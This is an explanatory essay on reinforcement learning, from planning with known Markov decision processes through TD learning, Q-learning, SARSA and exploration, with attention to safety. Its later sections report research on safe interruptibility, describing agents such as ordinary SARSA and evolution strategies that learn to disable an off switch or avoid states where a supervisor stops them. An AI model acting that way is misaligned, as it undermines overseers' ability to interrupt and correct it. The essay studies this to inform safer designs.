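# Reinforcement learning in unknown environments with unknown rewards, and what the move away from planning with a known model means for safety

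## Planning when the environment and the reward are known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward later. Programmers have used the method to build strong backgammon and Go programs, control robots and, more recently, train language models to carry out long tasks on computers.

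Reinforcement learning grew partly out of the mathematics of making decisions in sequence when the result of each is uncertain. That mathematics took shape in the 1950s and started by assuming that the decision-maker already has a full description of how the environment responds to each action and what each outcome is worth. A computer can use this description to work out the best behaviour in advance, without trying anything out, which is called planning. A reinforcement learning agent has only part of the description, or none of it, and must learn by acting. Many of the worries about the safety of such agents stem from this difference, but some dangers exist even when the environment and rewards are fully known.

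In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) defines planning as solving a decision problem with a known mathematical model, and learning as solving one without an explicit model. Here, a model means the rules of the environment and its rewards, not a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count the planning methods of the 1950s as reinforcement learning too, because the theory of the two cases is nearly the same, though they acknowledge that this feels "a little unnatural".

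### Markov decision processes

The usual form for such a description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a workshop has one machine, which is either Working or Broken. These are the *states* of the process. While the machine is Working, the agent that runs it has two *actions*, careful use and fast use. Careful use gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine Working. Fast use gives a reward of 2, but with probability p it breaks the machine. A Broken machine gives no reward, and no action repairs it.

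The *transition probabilities* are the chances of moving from one state to another, given an action. For example, fast use leads from Working to Broken with probability p and back to Working with probability 1 − p. The *rewards* are the payments, and the *reward function* assigns them to states and actions. Sutton and Barto combine the transition probabilities and the reward function into one function, P(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the agent lands in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Anything else one might want to know about the environment follows from that function.

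"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, which seems right. Suppose fast use gradually wore the machine down, so that the tenth fast run was riskier than the first. The description "working" would then be too coarse, and the state would have to include a count of past fast runs.

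A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and that figure is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives more weight to later rewards. At 0.9, the value used in the workshop example, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late is worth about 0.35. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short article with the same title as the textbook, explains that discounting is mathematically the simplest way to handle an agent that may go on acting without limit. The choice of γ still has consequences, as the machine example will show.

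The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. Always using the machine carefully is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For fast use, call the value v. The agent gets 2 now; with probability 1 − p it still has a Working machine one step later, worth 0.9v from today's standpoint; otherwise it has nothing. So v = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)v, and therefore

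v = 2 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

This comes to 10.53 at p = 0.10 and 9.62 at p = 0.12. Always choosing fast use is better than always choosing careful use at p = 0.10, but worse at p = 0.12. The two are equally good at p = 1/9, about 0.111.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following a stated policy afterwards. It matters a great deal once the agent has to learn. With p = 0.10, for example, a single fast run followed by careful use for ever has a Q-value of 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. This is slightly better than the 10 from careful use throughout, which suggests that careful use is not the best policy.

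### The Bellman equation

Most problems have far too many policies to compare by hand. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ fixed policies, more than 10³⁰. The mathematician Richard Bellman based his method for avoiding this comparison on the principle of optimality, which is that the remaining part of a best plan, from any point along it, is itself a best plan from that point. In Bertsekas's example, if the fastest route by car from Los Angeles to Boston runs through Chicago, then the Chicago-to-Boston part is also the fastest route for somebody who starts in Chicago. One can therefore find the best plans for the final steps first and build backwards from them.

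Written for an MDP, the principle becomes the Bellman optimality equation, in which V(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a) × [ r + γV(s′) ]

The sum Σ runs over every next state s′ and every reward r that could follow. Inside the brackets stand the reward that arrives at once and the value of the state where the agent ends up, discounted by one step. Multiplying by P(s′, r | s, a) and summing gives an average over what might happen. The result for each action is its Q-value, Q(s, a), on the understanding that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and "max over a" picks the largest. For the Working machine the whole equation reduces to

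V = max( 1 + 0.9V, 2 + 0.9(1 − p)V ),

with careful use on the left and fast use on the right. Broken has value 0.

V appears on both sides, so the equation gives a condition that the correct values must satisfy, but not a method for finding them. Each state has its own equation. For a discounted MDP with finitely many states, exactly one set of values satisfies all the equations, and any policy that picks a maximising action in each state under those values is optimal.

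The same condition can also be put in terms of Q-values alone:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) × [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

An agent that has Q can choose the action with the largest Q-value without using the model, whereas an agent that has only V must use the model to look one step ahead and compare actions. The planner still needs the model to compute Q, but methods that estimate Q from experience avoid this too.

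### Value iteration and policy iteration

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a physical system whose condition is determined by a set of "state variables" and about which someone must make a series of decisions over time. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) adds the transition probabilities. Its motivating example is a machine with several possible sources of failure. After each item, the operator decides whether to carry on, inspect one of the sources, or replace parts, with the aim of keeping the expected cost of production down. The state lists, for each source, the number of items produced since it was last examined.

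Bellman's recurrence defines the best result with N items left to produce as the best sum of an immediate term and the expected result with N − 1 items left. He proved that as N grows, the total settles into growing at a steady rate, which is the same from every starting state. His proof assumed that, whatever the decision, every state could lead to every other in one step with at least some minimum probability. He remarked that weaker conditions would be enough, as long as the states form one interlinked system. The workshop's machine does not meet even those conditions, because it cannot go from Broken back to Working. The equation in the previous section can handle a permanent breakdown because it has a discount factor, which Bellman's recurrence lacks.

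*Value iteration* is this recurrence with discounting added. It starts with any guess at the values, such as zero everywhere, puts that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values hardly change. For the machine with p = 0.10, the rounds are as follows:

| Round | Careful use now | Fast use now | New value of Working |
|---|---|---|---|
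| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 9.05 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| 20 | 10.30 | 10.37 | 10.37 |
| Limit | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.53 |

In round 2, for instance, careful use gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 and fast use gives 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.62. Each round removes 19% of the remaining error. Fast use has the higher value in every round, but by the end the two are nearly equal, at 10.53 and 10.47.

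At p = 0.12, fast use has the higher value for the first fifteen rounds of value iteration, and careful use has the higher value from the sixteenth on. This is because, when the values start at zero, the value after n rounds is the best expected return with only n uses left, and with fifteen or fewer left the machine isn't worth sparing. Stopping value iteration too early can therefore give the wrong policy. Continuing until the values settle avoids this.

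*Policy iteration* works on policies directly. The usual reference is Howard (1960), *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, although Sutton and Barto also credit Bellman. Howard (2002) recalled that he had not known of Bellman's ideas on the subject when he was writing the thesis, but said his adviser might have. The method computes the value of a policy, then checks in each state whether taking a different action now and following the old policy afterward would do better. If so, it switches to that action. Suppose the workshop starts with careful use, worth 10. At p = 0.10, one fast run followed by careful use is worth 10.1, so the policy changes to fast use, worth 10.53. Going back to careful use for one step would give 10.47, so no further change helps and the calculation stops. At p = 0.12, one fast run followed by careful use is worth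 9.92, so the policy remains careful use.

Each switch either improves the policy or shows that it is already optimal, and a finite MDP has finitely many fixed policies, so the process must end, often quickly. In an example from Sutton and Barto, Jack runs two car-rental sites that each hold up to 20 cars, so there are 441 states. He earns $10 for each rental, pays $2 for every car he moves overnight, and knows the average number of requests and returns at each site. Policy iteration started with a policy of never moving a car and reached the optimal policy after four revisions.

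### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

The workshop can work out before anyone switches the machine on that it should use it carefully at p = 0.12, without having to break a machine to learn this. Anyone who has the model can check the answer by putting the claimed values into the Bellman equation. Only one set of values satisfies the equation, so if the two sides agree, the values are correct. For a machine worth 10.53 at p = 0.10, the check takes one line of arithmetic.

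A check of this kind is more useful than judging whether the plan looks sensible. Sutton and Barto describe a gambler who wants to turn his money into $100 by betting on a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time. When he has $50, an optimal policy stakes all of it on one flip, which looks reckless but wins with probability 0.4. If he bets a dollar at a time, as a cautious person might, he reaches $100 only about once in 640 million attempts, because the odds are against him on every flip and he has to make many more of them. We can calculate both probabilities from the model without anyone placing a bet.

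When p = 0.10, the optimal policy is fast use, which breaks the machine after ten runs on average. The chance that it is still Working after twenty runs is about 12%. The plan is correct for the model, but it leaves the workshop without a machine. If other people were relying on the machine, this harms them, and optimizing the reward does not prevent it, because the reward function does not include their loss.

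A known model does give people a chance to notice that a plan will wear out the machine, and to see clearly what would have to change. One remedy is a one-time penalty for breaking the machine; any penalty above 1 makes careful use the better policy. Raising the discount factor also works. The better policy switches at p = (1 − γ)/γ, so at p = 0.10 careful use is better for any γ above about 0.909, and moving γ from 0.90 to 0.91 is enough to change the plan. Many textbooks introduce the discount factor as a mathematical convenience, but here it determines whether the plan destroys the equipment. Somebody still has to read the plan, object to it and change the numbers. Otherwise, a planner with perfect knowledge will wear the machine out, as a learner might, but without experimenting along the way.

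### What planning takes for granted

Sutton and Barto say that solving the Bellman equation outright requires accurate knowledge of the dynamics, enough computing power, and the Markov property, and that these conditions are "rarely true in practice." Their term "dynamics" covers both transitions and rewards. Separating the two helps with questions of safety, because an agent may know how its environment changes without knowing what its designers want it to do, or the reverse.

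Planning therefore assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In the workshop, this means knowing p well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1/9. Without p, we cannot calculate whether careful or fast use is better. Barto notes that in many problems of interest, nobody has the complete model needed even to write down the Bellman equations.

Planning with a known model also assumes a known reward function. The planner can look up the reward for a broken machine without having to break one. During planning, the agent receives no reward signal that a faulty sensor could corrupt or its own actions could influence. The reward function may still be a poor statement of what people want, as with the machine at p = 0.10, but it is written down and anyone can read it.

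The state space must also be small enough to compute over. Bellman's machine, with five sources of failure and a count from 0 to 99 for each, has 100⁵ states, or ten billion, and every further source multiplies that by a hundred. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Dynamic programming, his name for this family of methods, handles large state spaces better than competing methods, and Sutton and Barto report that it can solve MDPs with millions of states. The rules of backgammon and the reward for winning are completely known, but the game has about 10²⁰ states. Sutton and Barto say that a computer updating a million states a second would need over a thousand years for one round of value iteration. That understates the time, since 10²⁰ divided by a million is 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years.

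## Learning to act without a model

Statisticians were studying decisions with an incomplete model two decades before Bellman published his equation. In 1933 William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments when nobody yet knows which is better. He suggested assigning patients to each treatment in proportion to the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the better one. Herbert Robbins generalized the question in 1952. Researchers now call it the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player faces several levers, each paying out at an unknown rate, and has to find the good ones while playing for money. However, a bandit has only one state, so a bad pull costs a coin but leaves every lever available, whereas a mistake with the workshop's machine can remove later options.

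Engineers faced the same problem in systems whose state does change. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called it dual control, because every input to an unknown system both steers it and reveals something about how it responds. Bellman counted the controller's knowledge as part of the state. In the workshop, the state would then include the number of fast runs the machine has survived, since each one is evidence that p is low. In principle this turns learning back into planning, but it also multiplies the number of states, and dynamic programming already handled large numbers of states poorly.

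It takes less computation to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, solve the estimated MDP as if it were correct, and repeat as the estimates change. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, call such methods indirect and say that most of the engineering work on unknown Markov processes had used them. In a direct method, the agent improves its policy without forming a model.

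Direct methods come more from psychology and board games than from control engineering. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 scored positions and learned by adjusting those scores towards the scores of later positions. The rules were known, but the program had to learn which positions tend to lead to a win. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied a related idea to a pole hinged on a moving cart. Their program's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One part of the program learned to predict failure, and a second part used changes in those predictions to adjust how it pushed the cart, so the program could learn that a push was bad before the pole fell. In 1988 Sutton analysed the prediction method separately from the control problem, under the name temporal-difference learning.

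The connection with Bellman's work came last. Watkins, in a short history on his university web page, recalls reading the pole-balancing paper on a flight home from a conference in 1987 and wondering what theory could explain why the method worked. He found one in a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in his company's library. The book assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins asked whether a small animal living inside the MDP, seeing one state at a time and not knowing the MDP's structure, could still learn an optimal policy. His May 1989 thesis contained the method now called Q-learning.

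Later that year, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, set out the relationship between the two fields. They wrote that dynamic programming methods are not learning methods because these methods rely on "complete prior knowledge" of the problem. The simplest reinforcement learning systems use the real system in place of a model. This matters a great deal for safety, because such a learner finds out the value of a damaging outcome, such as a broken machine, by causing it.

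The feedback is also less informative than in most machine learning. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton distinguishes evaluation from instruction. Instruction provides the right answer, whereas a reward only measures how good the agent's action was. The agent has to try other actions to find out whether any of them is better.

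### The temporal-difference error

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy and has a rough estimate V(s) of the value of each state. If the estimates were right, V(s) would equal the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. That is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Barto and colleagues start from the gap between the two sides. Without the transition probabilities the agent cannot compute the average, so it substitutes the one reward r and the one next state s′ that it has just observed. The result is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

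δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new figure:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the estimate. A single observation may mislead, but over many visits the next states occur roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so experience supplies the weights that a planner would take from the model.

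Sutton and Barto illustrate the TD error with a drive home from work, counting minutes in place of rewards and leaving out the discount. On leaving the office, the driver expects to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later he reaches his car, sees that it is raining, and expects another 35. The TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. He leaves the highway 15 minutes after that and expects 15 more, an error of 15 + 15 − 35 = −5. A slow truck adds 5 minutes to his predicted total, the next stretch adds 3, and he gets home after 43 minutes. The errors add up to 13, the difference between the actual time and his first estimate.

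He could also have waited until he got home and then corrected every estimate against the actual time. Monte Carlo methods do this, and they need no model either. But they learn nothing until the episode is over, and some tasks never end. The TD method corrects each estimate as soon as the next one is available, but that next estimate is also a guess.

Sutton and Barto compare Monte Carlo and TD learning on eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B; six end with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. Six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1, so B's estimated value is 3/4. A Monte Carlo method estimates A's value as 0, because the only episode that began there earned nothing. TD learning, run repeatedly over the same episodes, estimates it as 3/4, because A led to B with no reward along the way.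 If the process is Markov, the TD estimate should predict future rewards better.

A planner would also reach this answer by building the most likely model from those eight episodes and solving it. TD learning reaches it without storing a model. For n states, TD learning stores n values, while a table of transition probabilities can need on the order of n² entries, and solving the model conventionally can take on the order of n³ steps. But the agent has to go over its experience repeatedly, and when that experience is limited, it can only reach the answer that fits the model the experience suggests, which may be a poor one.

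### Q-learning and SARSA

Since an agent without a model cannot choose its actions from state values alone, Watkins's method learns Q-values. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The part in brackets is again a TD error. Its first two terms form the target, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with one observed outcome in place of the average over all possible outcomes. The update changes only the entry for the action just taken.

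Here are three updates for the workshop's machine. Both Q-values start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9 as before. The agent happens to choose fast use each time, and the third use breaks the machine.

| Fast use | Reward | Machine afterwards | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Working | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | Working | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 | 1 | 1.95 |
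| Third | 2 | Broken | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 1.95 | 1.975 |

The estimate for fast use goes up on the step that destroys the machine. The third use still gave a reward of 2, slightly more than the total of 1.95 that the agent expected, so the error was positive. If the machine had survived, the estimate would have risen to about 2.85, and the break's only effect on the update was to make the increase smaller.

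For an experienced agent whose estimate had already reached 10.5, close to its true value at p = 0.10, the same break would have given an error of 2 − 10.5 = −8.5 and cut the estimate to 6.25. The more reward the agent has learned to expect from the machine, the more a break lowers its estimate, and at the start it expects none. An inexperienced agent is therefore the most likely to break the machine without its estimates falling.

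The agent never tried careful use in these three steps. If it is purely greedy, always taking the action with the highest current estimate, it never will. After the first fast use, the estimate is 1 for fast use and 0 for careful use, and since no reward in the workshop is negative, the estimate for fast use cannot fall to 0. If the agent had chosen careful use first, when the two estimates were equal, it would have settled on careful use and never tried fast use. A common remedy, called ε-greedy, is to choose an action at random with some small probability ε and act greedily the rest of the time.

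Random choices raise a question about what the agent should be estimating. The target in Q-learning contains the best next action, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. A second method, SARSA, uses the next action a′ that the agent actually takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Suppose that after the second fast use in the table, the agent randomly chooses careful use, whose estimate is still 0. SARSA's target is then 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, and the new estimate for fast use is 1.5, compared with 1.95 under Q-learning.

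Over many such steps, SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random choices, which makes it an on-policy method. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of acting as well as possible from now on, even while the agent follows a different policy. The two methods differ only in which policy chooses the next action used in the target. A variant called Expected SARSA averages the values of the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. It becomes Q-learning if the weights come from the greedy policy instead.

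Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overstate the value of the best action. If several actions are all worth 0 but their estimates scatter around 0, the largest estimate will usually be above 0. Sutton and Barto show the harm in a task where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to many actions whose rewards vary widely but average −0.1. Going left is always a mistake, but Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, because some of the many noisy estimates are above 0 by chance. Even after long training, it goes left about 5 percentage points too often. Double Q-learning corrects this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. A planner with the right model doesn't have this bias, because it computes the averages exactly.

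### Policy gradients

The agent can also adjust its policy directly, without ranking actions by their Q-values. In a policy gradient method, a set of numbers θ determines the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s, and the agent changes θ in the direction that increases the expected return.

That direction appears to depend on the environment, since the return does. The probability of a whole run of states and actions is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. When we differentiate with respect to θ, the environment's terms drop out. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE method of 1992 uses this to update the policy after each run. For every action taken, with G the return that followed it,

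θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in θ that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. In words, the agent makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed.

In the same example of three fast uses, suppose the agent initially chooses fast use with probability one half, controlled by a single number θ through the S-shaped logistic curve. The returns after the three uses are 5.42, 3.8 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, one update after the run again makes the agent more likely to choose the action that destroyed the machine, raising the probability of fast use from 50% to about 64%.

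Part of the trouble here is that all the rewards are positive, so any action the agent tries becomes more likely. Programmers usually subtract a baseline, such as the estimated value of the state, so that only better-than-expected results strengthen an action. Actor–critic methods, of which the 1983 pole balancer was one of the first, learn this estimate by temporal differences alongside the policy. The agent also needs experience to learn the baseline, which corrects the update only once it is roughly right.

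### When the estimates become correct

Q-learning provably finds the right answer when the Q-values are stored in a table. Watkins sketched a proof in his thesis. Peter Dayan pointed out that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992. The corrected proof needs two main conditions.

First, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, infinitely often. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition, because any method guaranteed to find the best policy must meet it. Second, the step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can correct any starting error, however large, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random variation eventually averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both requirements. A constant step size of 0.5, as in the table above,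 has an infinite sum of squares, so the estimates would keep fluctuating. For SARSA to reach the optimal policy, the agent must also become greedy in the limit, for instance by making fewer random choices over time.

The workshop cannot meet the first condition, even though that condition may be mathematically weak. Once the machine breaks, the agent never sees the Working state again, so its estimate stays at 1.975. The proof applies only if somebody replaces the machine after every break. With endless replacements and enough experience of both actions, Q-learning does reach the planner's values of 10.53 and 10.47 at p = 0.10.

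The proof also does not establish how long this takes. If p = 0.10, it takes about 2,900 fast uses, which break about 290 machines, to determine from the observed breakage rate that p is below the switching point of 1/9, with a margin of two standard errors.

Few practical problems fit in a table. In backgammon, for instance, a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of the states. The usual solution is function approximation, in which a neural network or some other formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, computes the estimates. Each update changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for many other states. This lets a program play well in positions it has never seen. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used function approximation in the early 1990s to reach the level of the best human players. However, the proof no longer applies, because it relied on each table entry changing on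 its own.

This can fail badly even in a small example. Suppose one weight w sets the values of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second with no reward, and the second ends the episode with no reward, so both have a true value of 0. With w = 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an update at the first state has an error of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, which raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's value, so the next error is larger, and w grows without limit if the agent keeps updating only the first state. Updating the second state on every visit as well would prevent this, because the error there is −2w and the update lowers w by more than the first update raised it.

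Off-policy methods can update states unevenly, because they learn about one policy from the experience of another, which may visit the states in quite different proportions. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, off-policy learning and targets built from the method's own estimates "the deadly triad". When Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1991, nobody knew how far the guarantees extended beyond tables. Researchers have since proved that TD learning converges for a fixed policy when the estimates are a weighted sum of features and the agent learns on-policy. No comparable general guarantee covers Q-learning with a neural network. Programs that learn values with a neural network often work very well, as TD-Gammon did. But without a model, nobody can check the learned values against the Bellman equation, so the evidence for them is how the programs have performed in the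 situations where people have tried them.

### Walking along a cliff

The choice between Q-learning and SARSA can affect how dangerous an agent is while it learns. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this in a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting, and in both methods the agent chooses a random action 10% of the time.

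The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. After some early trial and error, Q-learning finds the values of this route and the agent follows it, but it still makes random moves that occasionally take it over the edge. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. It falls less often and collects more reward per episode, even though Q-learning better estimates the reward an agent could get by always choosing the best move.

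A random move goes down a quarter of the time, so on each square along the edge the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling. It therefore loses an average of 2.5 points per step, or about 25 over the ten squares, while a route along the top row takes only four extra steps. SARSA learns to take the detour because its target includes the random moves, so its estimates reflect this loss. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next move, which never goes over the edge.

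Both methods are correct for the policies they evaluate. If the random moves stop after training, walking along the edge is safe in this grid, and Q-learning has found the better route. SARSA would also find it if the agent gradually reduced its random moves, because those moves are the only reason SARSA avoids the edge. If the ground were slippery, the slips would be part of the environment's transition probabilities, and Q-learning would avoid the edge too. The danger comes from learning values for a policy without random moves while the agent still makes them.

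The agent can also recover from every fall, because it only loses 100 points and returns to the start. On the edge route, about one attempt in four ends in a fall, so the agent falls well over a hundred times in the experiment's 500 episodes. SARSA has to fall too before it learns to stay away, because it isn't told where the cliff is. A robot that fell off a real cliff would have to be repaired before it could learn from its first fall.

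### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent's next action may differ from the one it would choose because it is exploring at random or because a person steps in and stops it. The worry is that the agent will learn to avoid being stopped, and whether it does depends on the same term in the update.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay inside and sort boxes. The designers stated the rewards correctly, but their own interventions changed what the robot had reason to do.

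Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the limit, it acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and SARSA does not.

The counterexample for SARSA uses a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state where the reward is 1 per step but a supervisor sometimes forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays where it is, and the supervisor never gets to interrupt it.

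Q-learning and SARSA both record the forced action under its own entry in the table, where a low value does no harm, but they update the preceding step differently. SARSA uses the forced action in the target, so the low value spreads back to the decision to enter the second state. Q-learning uses the best available action, as if the agent had been free to choose, so the decision to enter keeps its value of 2. Ignoring future departures from the best policy is useful here because a supervisor causes them, but it sent Q-learning over the cliff when the agent's own random moves caused them. Orseau and Armstrong show that SARSA needs only a small change to avoid the effect of forced actions, which is to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy whenever the supervisor forces one.

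The theorem assumes a finite MDP in which every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover permanent mistakes. The supervisor's interruptions must sometimes fail at first, because an agent that never gets to act in some state cannot learn about it. Their probability of success may approach 1 only gradually, as the agent gains experience. The theorem also covers only the behaviour that learning converges to, so an agent may still behave badly around interruptions while it is learning. A weaker version holds for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but that agent is impossible to compute.

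*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the result does not divide learners simply into off-policy ones that tolerate interruption and on-policy ones that resist it. The repaired SARSA is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. In the paper's analysis, an agent's incentive depends on the condition that its estimates satisfy once learning has finished. The agent has no incentive to avoid interruption if that condition describes the environment without the interference, but it does have one if the method simply looks for the policy with the highest total reward actually received.

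Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, weights each action by the return that followed it. An interruption lowers that return, so REINFORCE would probably discourage whatever led to the interruption. Langlois and Everitt tested evolution strategies, which try out varied policies and favour those that collect more reward, but they did not test a policy gradient method.

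They used two small grid tasks that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless it goes out of its way to disable an off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves become random and it has trouble reaching the goal. Langlois and Everitt trained each learner for 100 million steps, in 15 separate runs, with these results:

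| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired SARSA | No | Yes |
| Ordinary SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The entry for the repaired SARSA in the first task is less certain than the others. The agent became more likely to disable the switch towards the end of training, and individual runs went back and forth between the two behaviours, which the paper attributes to a fixed step size.

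No learner got both tasks right. Those that ignored interference left the switch alone but also ignored the damage whisky would do to their control, while those that allowed for interference avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The designers can separate the two cases by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and recording the action the agent chose instead of the stumble that followed. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the supervisor. But somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should learn about, and the agent may end up ignoring a form of damage that nobody thought of.

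## How a learner decides what to try, and what it costs

An agent in the whisky task can find out what whisky does only by drinking it, whereas a planner could look it up in its model. A learner's actions bring information as well as reward, and the information may improve every later choice. Exploration means taking an action for that information, even though doing so lowers expected reward now. An agent that never explores can get stuck on the first action that happens to give reward, as the greedy agent in the workshop did.

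### Random trial and optimism

The random choices of the ε-greedy rule do not depend on what the agent has already tried. The rule often works well enough when rewards are frequent, but it fails badly when the only reward comes after a long run of correct choices.

An agent starts in the first of N states arranged in a chain. In every state, one action moves it forward one state and the other sends it back to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. Until the agent gets there, all its estimates are 0, so even a greedy agent has no basis for preferring either action and picks between them at random. To reach the last state, it has to choose "forward" N − 1 times in a row, which takes 2ᴺ − 2 steps on average.

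Now suppose the agent assumes the best about any action it has not tried, and so always heads for the nearest untried one. It may try the wrong action first in each state and have to walk up the chain again. But if one trial is enough to learn what an action does, it makes each mistake only once and reaches the last state in at most (N − 1)(N + 2)/2 steps.

| States in the chain | Random trial, average steps | Optimism, at most |
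|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 54 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 209 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,274 |

At a million steps a second, the random agent would need about 36 years for the chain of 50. An ε-greedy agent does even worse if going back gives a small reward, because going back is then the greedy action. With ε = 0.1, the agent goes forward only 5% of the time, and even the chain of ten takes about 540 billion steps on average.

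R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies optimism to MDPs in general. It treats an action in a state as unknown until the agent has tried it there a set number of times, and it plans as if every unknown action led to the highest possible reward forever. The resulting policy either earns a high reward or quickly takes the agent to something unknown, and the agent then learns its real value. In the workshop, this agent would have to treat Broken as possibly the best state until it had been there.

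*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes UCRL2, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, with a plausible margin of error for each, instead of using a fixed number of trials. Among all the MDPs within those margins, it picks the one that allows the highest average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It computes a new policy whenever the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state doubles. The margins narrow as the agent gathers more trials, which leaves less room for optimistic estimates.

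Posterior sampling extends Thompson's 1933 rule for choosing between treatments. The agent assigns a probability to each MDP it might be in, draws one at random according to those probabilities, follows that MDP's best policy for a while, and then updates the probabilities. If it assigns some probability to a reward at the far end of the chain, it will eventually draw an MDP that has one and walk all the way there, whereas the random agent fails because it makes a new random choice at every step.

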